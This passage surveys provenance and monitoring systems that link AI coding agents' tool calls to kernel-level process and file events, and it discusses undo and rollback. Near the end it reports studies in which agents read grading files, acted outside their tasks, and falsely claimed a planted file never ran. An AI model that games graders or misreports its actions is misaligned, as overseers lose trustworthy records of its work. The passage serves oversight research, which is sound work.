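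The only test with a real agent framework was a single run of AutoGen, with a small model on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded four model requests, four replies and the framework's connection to the model server, and built a graph with 60 nodes. The framework adapter supplied three process references, all of which matched the framework's own process.

This shows that the parts of ExecWeave work together. It doesn't test whether ExecWeave can find the right process among several, which is the hard part. Linking three agents to one shared process also doesn't show which agent was responsible for anything that process did.

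### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden doesn't look for the process that ran a particular command. It starts with a mark on the agent's process and passes the mark along according to four rules:

| Event | What Agent-Warden does | Where this can go too far |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts a child or runs a new program | The child inherits the mark, and a process keeps it when it changes programs | A background server started by the agent keeps the mark while working for others |
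| A marked process writes a file | The file gets the mark | The mark covers the whole file, even if the agent changed one line |
| A process reads a marked file | The process gets the mark | The process may ignore what it read |
| A marked child exits | Its parent gets the mark | The parent may never use the child's output |

The last column is partly inference from the rules, though Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule can produce false links.

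Each object on the machine has a value of 0 or 1. When an event carries influence from object u to object v, the new value of v is 1 if either object's value was already 1. The paper describes this as Boolean matrix multiplication, but the program updates only one value per event, which helps keep it fast.

The rules never change a 1 back to a 0, so marks can only accumulate while the objects exist. If an agent edits a shared configuration file, every program that later reads it gets the mark, as does every file those programs then write.

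The exit rule can make this much worse. Cui and colleagues note that an orphaned process's new parent may be systemd, the program that starts and manages a Linux machine's services. When process 4130 exits in the four-call session, the rule could put the mark on systemd, and every service that systemd starts afterwards would inherit it. A search for the agent's effects would then return many processes unrelated to the agent.

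Agent-Warden can follow influence that AgentSight would miss. In one of its tests, tens of seconds after the agent finished its main task, an unrelated program read a file the agent had created. The file still carried Agent-Warden's mark. AgentSight's time window would have closed long before the read, and its filter would have discarded the event anyway.

To measure overhead, Cui and colleagues repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times, across 90 rounds. On an AMD desktop processor, the two versions of Agent-Warden added 0.2% and 1.1% to the running time, less than the variation between rounds. On a slower ARM processor, both added 3.5%. The workload imitated an agent's system calls but did not include a real agent.

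### From a mark for the agent to a label for each call

Agent-Warden's mark is only yes or no, so its 120 successful runs support links to the agent as a whole, not to individual tool calls. Labeling each tool call separately would require several design changes. Nobody involved in these systems reports testing this, so the following is analysis.

AgentLoupe is a partial solution. Like AgentSight, it reads model traffic, but it also assigns each new user prompt a unique number and passes that number through processes, files and network connections. Bao and colleagues tested it on an attack in which an agent installed a scheduled job. The system's scheduler later ran the job and opened a connection to the attacker. AgentLoupe traced the connection back through the labelled script to the agent's session.

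That number covered five exchanges with the model, so it was still too broad to identify a tool call. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses true ones. AgentLoupe increased the running time of the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

To label each call, the monitor would first need a reliable starting point. The model's reply contains the call IDs, but it often arrives compressed and in fragments. AgentLoupe recognises prompts and replies inside the kernel by searching for a few keywords, and leaves the full decoding to a program outside the kernel. By the time that program has extracted an ID, a quick tool may already have finished. The monitor could save the kernel events and label them afterwards, but it would then have to recompute every inherited label from the start.

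The monitor must also decide which work gets which label. If one reply requests calls A and B, the new shell's command line could identify B. But network traffic and system calls may not contain enough information to separate overlapping edits inside process 4100 without markers from the framework.

The rules for combining labels also matter, because the exit rule would bring back dependency explosion. It would give the framework the label of every call whose shell exits, and the framework would pass all its accumulated labels to every file it edits. Storing the labels isn't a problem, since one bit for each of 300 calls takes only 38 bytes per process or file.

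AgentLoupe avoids this by allowing each process only one label at a time. When a new prompt arrives, the process gets a new label, and AgentLoupe records a link to the old one. It also stops an older label from replacing a newer one. This works reasonably well for consecutive prompts, but less well for overlapping tool calls. If a background test from call B opens a file that a later call, E, has just written, E's label would replace B's, and the test's next change would appear to come from E.

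According to slides from a talk at the MCP Dev Summit, storing one entry in an eBPF map for each MCP request is enough to attribute all the system calls in a process tree. That could work if the tool server starts a new process for each request. But if one server process handles two requests at once, a single entry for its PID can't represent both, and the second request may overwrite the first.

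### Comparing the three systems

| | AgentSight | ExecWeave | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Model traffic, and kernel events from the agent's process tree | Reported tool calls, and either process snapshots or strace records | Process starts and exits, file reads and writes, and renames |
| What it infers | Which model reply led to an action | Which process ran a command | What the agent may have influenced |
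| If several calls could be responsible | Not specified | It draws no edge | It doesn't distinguish between calls |
| What its developers measured | Extra time on three agent tasks | Missed processes, and extra time with snapshots | Whether one expected chain appeared, and extra time on an artificial workload |
| What remains unmeasured | How many links are right | How many links are right on real commands, and the cost of strace | How many marks are false |

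The overhead figures in the three papers aren't comparable, because ExecWeave's test programs did almost nothing except use files and processes, while AgentSight's agent spent much of its time waiting for a model.

Combining the systems could offset some of their weaknesses. With an eBPF collector that sees short-lived processes, ExecWeave's abstention rule would make fewer false matches, but it would also abstain more often, since some commands that now have one visible candidate would have two. Agent-Warden's marks could then show where the changes went, as long as the graph kept "call B ran this process" separate from "this process may have been influenced by the agent".

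The missing accuracy test wouldn't be especially hard to run. Researchers could modify a framework to record the PID of every shell and the start and end of every edit, and hide those records from the tool under test. They could then compare the tool's links with the records on sessions with parallel calls, background processes and tool servers that were already running. They would need to count correct, wrong and missing links separately, because a tool could avoid wrong links by drawing none.

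## Tracing between tool calls and changed files

Once the graph has cross-layer edges, searching it for paths can answer the questions about the four-call session. Someone can start at the broken config.yaml and follow edges back to the tool calls that led to it, or start at a tool call and follow edges forward to everything it changed.

The examples below assume that the graph links all four calls to the right processes, using the framework's own records and the ID that the tool server disclosed for call D. They also assume that the collector records deletions.

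### Path queries in PQL

PASSv2's developers took part in the First Provenance Challenge, in which seven of the nine set questions involved paths. *Choosing a Data Model and Query Language for Provenance* (Holland, Braun and colleagues, 2008) explains why ordinary query languages handled these badly. A relational database stores a graph as a list of nodes and edges, so each step along a path needs another join, and a path of unknown length needs an awkward recursive query. XML organises data as a tree, which doesn't suit a file with several ancestors.

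The team therefore designed Path Query Language (PQL), based on a Stanford language called Lorel. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues demonstrate it on the Kepler workflow whose input a colleague changed between two runs. The output that came out differently was atlas-x.gif. Their query, with its variables renamed here, finds everything behind it:

```
select Origin
from Provenance.file as Image
     Image.input* as Origin
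where Image.name = "atlas-x.gif"
```

The second line searches the files, and the last line keeps the one with the right name. `Image.input*` follows edges named `input` from that file to whatever it depends on, and the star means zero or more edges. The results include both Kepler's steps and the files that PASSv2 observed.

PQL users can also follow an edge in the other direction by adding `-of` to its name. For example, `input-of*` finds everything that descends from an object, so users can run it to find damage.

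Both kinds of query can return far too much, and Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues left pruning the results to later research. In an agent session, the ancestors of call B's shell include the framework, process 4100. A search that continues through 4100 may return every file the framework had read by then. One of the Challenge questions asked for ancestry only up to a chosen point, and Holland and colleagues wanted a language that could express this. For an agent, it is sensible to stop the search at tool calls.

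### Versions keep a path in time order

Suppose a backup program read config.yaml at 10.05 seconds and wrote a copy before call A edited the file. If config.yaml has only one node in the graph, the copy depends on config.yaml, which depends on call A, so the query would wrongly return A as an ancestor of the copy.

With versions, the copy depends on version 1 and A's edit produced version 2, so no path connects the edit to the copy. Processes need versions too. If process 4121 had written a log file at 10.22 and read config.yaml at 10.25, the log couldn't contain anything from config.yaml, but a single node for 4121 would still connect the two files. PASSv2 creates these versions as the records arrive.

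ExecWeave's graph instead merges repeated events, so 17 separate openings of a file can become one edge with a count of 17. Wong and Chen warn that a path in this graph doesn't by itself show that information flowed in that order. ExecWeave keeps the times of the first and last events on each edge, which are often enough to establish the order, but not if the relevant read happened between those times.

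### Calls and processes overlap

A provenance query also has to deal with records at different levels of detail, and neither calls nor processes are always the larger unit. Call B covers at least three processes (4120, 4121 and 4130), but process 4100 served both call A and call C.

*Ibis* (Olston and Das Sarma, Yahoo Research, 2011) gives rules for a similar problem. Yahoo's data passed through several systems, some of which recorded the history of whole tables and others the history of single cells. Ibis combines these records and determines which conclusions at one level of detail also hold at another.

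Each record in Ibis has the form (d1, p, d2), which means that part of process p produced all of data d2 by reading part of data d1. Ibis makes this distinction because creating a piece of data touches every byte of it, but a program seldom reads all of its input or runs all of its code.

An element lies "under" another if the other contains all of it. For example, a table cell lies under its row, its column and its table. In the agent session, process 4121 lies under call B, but process 4100 doesn't lie under call A because the process also worked on call C.

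Ibis can also represent overlaps. A user can define an element as the intersection of a row and a group of columns, and the part of process 4100 that worked on call A would be defined the same way. This part lies under both the process and the call, so it's the right place to attach A's edit.

Given a record (d1, p, d2), Ibis allows these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Data x feeds process q | d1 lies under x, and p lies under q |
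| Process q emits data y | p lies under q, and y lies under d2 |
| Data x influences data y in one step | d1 lies under x, and y lies under d2 |

In other words, a conclusion may name a larger input or a larger process than the record does, and a smaller output. It may not go the other way. Here is one valid and one invalid inference for the agent session:

- Valid: process 4121 produced version 3 of config.yaml, and 4121 lies under call B, so call B produced version 3.
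- Invalid: process 4100 produced version 2 of config.yaml, and call C ran in 4100, so call C produced version 2.

The invalid inference is from a process to one of the calls inside it. Replacing C with A makes the statement true, but the argument is still invalid without either a marker from the framework or evidence that A was the only call running inside the framework at the time.

Influence can also pass through several steps. If part of version 1 went into all of version 2, any part of version 2 that the next program used came from version 1. Ibis calls this influences(k), where k is the maximum number of steps.

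The chain can break when a step has a combined input. In the paper's example, a program merges film data from IMDB and Yahoo Movies by way of two intermediate files. Ibis can't infer that the IMDB table influenced the whole merged table, because the last step's record covers both intermediate files together, and the step may have used only the other one. Similarly, a record that a test run read "the project directory" wouldn't show that the run used the file that call A had edited.

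Two of Ibis's assumptions don't quite fit system calls. A process that appends a line to a log hasn't produced the earlier lines, so "all of d2" is wrong unless the record covers only the new bytes. Olston and Das Sarma suggest that users could choose between "part" and "all" for each link if they needed to. A kernel record also can't show that a program used what it read, as with the Python script that read every XML file to make one plot. Links based on system calls should therefore mean "may have influenced".

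Ibis was a prototype for data pipelines, and its developers had not yet worked on its speed. The rules are still useful because they expose an easy mistake in reading a graph, which is to treat an edge to process 4100 as an edge to everything inside that process.

### Backward from the final config.yaml

The broken file is version 3 of config.yaml. A PQL query for the tool calls behind it could look like this, with made-up names for the version and type attributes:

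```
select Call
from Provenance.file as Config
     Config.input* as Call
where Config.name = "config.yaml"
  and Config.version = 3
  and Call.type = "TOOL_CALL"
```

Version 3 leads to process 4121, which wrote it at 10.30. From there the search follows two branches:

| Branch | Path | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | 4121, its parent 4120, then the call that started 4120 | B |
| What may have gone into it | 4121, version 2 (which it read at 10.25), then the call that wrote version 2 | A |

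The query returns both A and B. B's process, 4121, wrote the file. A supplied text that 4121 read 0.05 seconds before writing, and that text may or may not be in the file. A plain list of calls doesn't show this difference, so the graph should use different edge names for starting a process and reading a file. PQL can then search for one kind of path at a time.

The path also can't show which call introduced the wrong setting, so someone has to compare the versions' contents. If the setting is already in version 2, process 4121 only kept it. If it first appears in version 3, process 4121 introduced it, though possibly because of something it read in A's text.

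### Forward from call B

Following `input-of` edges from B leads to its shell, the shell's children, and then their effects: version 3 of config.yaml, the deletion of cache.db, and anything that later read version 3. If the tool server read config.yaml while making the commit, the list also includes the commit, even though call D requested it.

A deletion is harder to trace than a write. If a program looks for cache.db at 26 seconds and doesn't find it, it may create an empty database or use its default settings. No data passed from the deleted file to the program, so a query for the file's readers won't return the program. A collector could record the failed attempt to open the file, but not all do. ExecWeave's file-open edges, for example, describe only successful opens.

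The search can also reach calls that B may not have influenced. The framework collects the output of `make test` and sends it to the model, so a path leads from B back into process 4100 and on to C, D and every later call. B may have influenced some of these calls, since the model might have committed the changes because the tests passed. But the graph would contain the same path if the model had ignored the test results. The later calls therefore belong in a separate list of those the model made after receiving B's output.

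### Reversing B, and why A is harder

Suppose the user wants to undo call B, which directly changed config.yaml from version 2 to version 3 and deleted cache.db. Reversing both changes restores version 2 of config.yaml and the deleted database. A's edit stays in place because A produced version 2.

| What the user does | config.yaml | cache.db |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Version 3 | Missing |
| Reverses B | Version 2, with A's edit | Restored, if a copy exists |
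| Restores the file as it was before A | Version 1, with neither change | Missing |
| Reverses B, then A | Version 1 | Restored, if a copy exists |

Reversing A alone is unsafe because process 4121 built on A's version. Restoring version 1 would also discard B's change, which the user wanted to keep. Leaving version 3 alone would keep whatever A's text contributed to it. Removing only A's lines might work, but process 4121 could have written the other settings to match them, and nobody would have tested the resulting combination.

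*Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data by its operations, describes selective undo as computing the inverse of an old operation and adapting it to the current state. Deleting the operation from the history isn't enough. If a later write has replaced the same data, undoing the earlier write should have no effect. Process 4121 rewrote the whole file, so by this rule undoing A would leave version 3 unchanged. That's consistent, but a user who clicks "undo" probably expects something else.

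The safer approach is to reverse B, reverse A, and then repeat whatever part of B the user still needs. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar procedure for agents that acted on a faulty memory. The procedure traces the memory's effects, spares those with independent support, and replays the rest. It repairs only the agent's own records and memory. Repeating a tool call that has side effects requires either an environment that can be reset or a specific action that compensates for those effects. Rerunning `make test` would probably delete cache.db again, so running it on a copy of the project would be safer.

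### What has to be saved for a reversal

The graph can identify what to restore, but restoring it requires a saved copy of the old contents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works provide any form of rollback. It points out that the system has to record, at the time of the action, what a rollback will need.

OPENDEV, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), does this in two ways. The first is an operation log that saves each file's contents before the agent's own tools change the file. In the four-call session, the log would contain version 1 of config.yaml but not version 2 or cache.db, because B's processes didn't use OPENDEV's file tools. Simply undoing A from this log would write version 1 over B's work, the unsafe reversal described above.

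OPENDEV also takes a Git snapshot at every step that modifies files, and its undo command restores the files that differ from the snapshot. The snapshots cover changes by any program, but they can't separate A from B if both belong to the same step. Git also skips files that the project tells it to ignore, which often include caches.

Before restoring anything, the user should check that version 3 is still current, or the restoration could destroy someone's later edit. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that logs where its files came from and labels each one as current, stale or unverified. The assistant doesn't accept a matching size and modification time as proof that a file is unchanged, and a hash of the contents is a better check.

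Even an action with a standard undo may not be fully reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran controlled experiments with files, Git, SQLite databases and browsers. Recovery depended on what state the system had saved, what had changed since, and which recovery method they used. They also classified 536 tools by how reversible their actions are, but these ratings are tentative. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the published classification.

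For the four-call session, this means checking call D before reversing B. If D committed version 3, restoring config.yaml on disk leaves the wrong settings in the project's history. If someone has since copied that commit to another machine, undoing the changes recorded in the local graph won't remove the copy.

### When the two records disagree

All these queries combine the agent's log and the kernel's records into one account, but the two can conflict. In the table below, "reported" means the framework or a tool recorded the action, and "observed" means the kernel collector recorded it.

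| Case | Possible explanations | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and observed | The call did it, or another job changed the same file at about the same time | The change happened. Attributing it to the call still requires a sound link |
| Reported but not observed | The action never ran, it failed early, it happened on another machine, or the collector missed it | The framework recorded the action. Whether it happened is unresolved |
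| Observed but not reported | A tool's child process did it, an unrelated program did it, or the log is incomplete | The change happened. The missing report doesn't show that anyone hid it |
| Reported with different arguments | Someone edited the command, a program on the way altered it, the shell expanded it normally, or the link leads to the wrong process | If the link is right, the observed arguments describe what ran and the reported ones what the model requested |

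K-Dense BYOK calls a link between a step and a file "observed" when the tool names the file it works on, but the tool's own statement would count as a report in the table above.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* examined 47,828 shell calls by Claude Code and Codex on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool changed the arguments in 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, 80.7% of the calls ran the wrong action without reporting an error. The agent's log contained the original command and the result, but not what the program had received. Windows shells have their own quoting problems, so these rates don't apply directly to Linux.

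A text comparison would produce false alarms, because two differently written commands can mean the same thing. In the same study, comparing strings classified 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed. Comparing the two versions with the receiving program's own parser avoided this problem. Software that builds a joined graph should make the same comparison before marking a command as altered.

Scripts normally have effects that an agent's log doesn't report. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a helper script that reads a user's SSH keys and uploads them. The agent's log contains one command, with no record of the files or the remote host. Their tool records system calls and network traffic instead. They ran Codex three times on each of 77 tasks with three models. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did something unrelated to the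 task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%, which checking only the final result would not have revealed.

A model's description of its work is weaker evidence than the framework's log. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects containing a planted file with the same name as a module that a program would import. In one trial, the agent claimed that the planted file had never run, while the audit log showed 19 executions. The file ran in 62 trials. The agent expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them, but it mentioned the problem in its final report in only 13 of the 62.

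The researchers determined what had happened in those trials by linking the agent's commands to an independent history of the files. The files' final state wasn't enough, because a file at the path the planted code was supposed to write to could have come from that code, a later cleanup or the agent's own report.

The audit log could disprove the agent's claim because it contained the executions, but an empty log wouldn't have proved the claim. Ibis makes this difference explicit by assuming that its records are correct but possibly incomplete. A query such as "which files did call B change?" therefore returns only files supported by the records, though it may miss some. One such as "which files did no call change?" can return wrong answers, because a single missing record can put a changed file on the list.

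Olston and Das Sarma suggest recording which kinds of events a system captures completely and using that information to check negative answers, but they left this for future work. For an agent, the collector could record that it saved every `unlink` by the processes in B's control group from 10 to 30 seconds. If that is correct and the saved events include no deletion of settings.yaml, it's reasonable to conclude that those processes didn't use `unlink` to delete the file during that time. They could still have moved the file, deleted it at 31 seconds, or had a server outside the group delete it.
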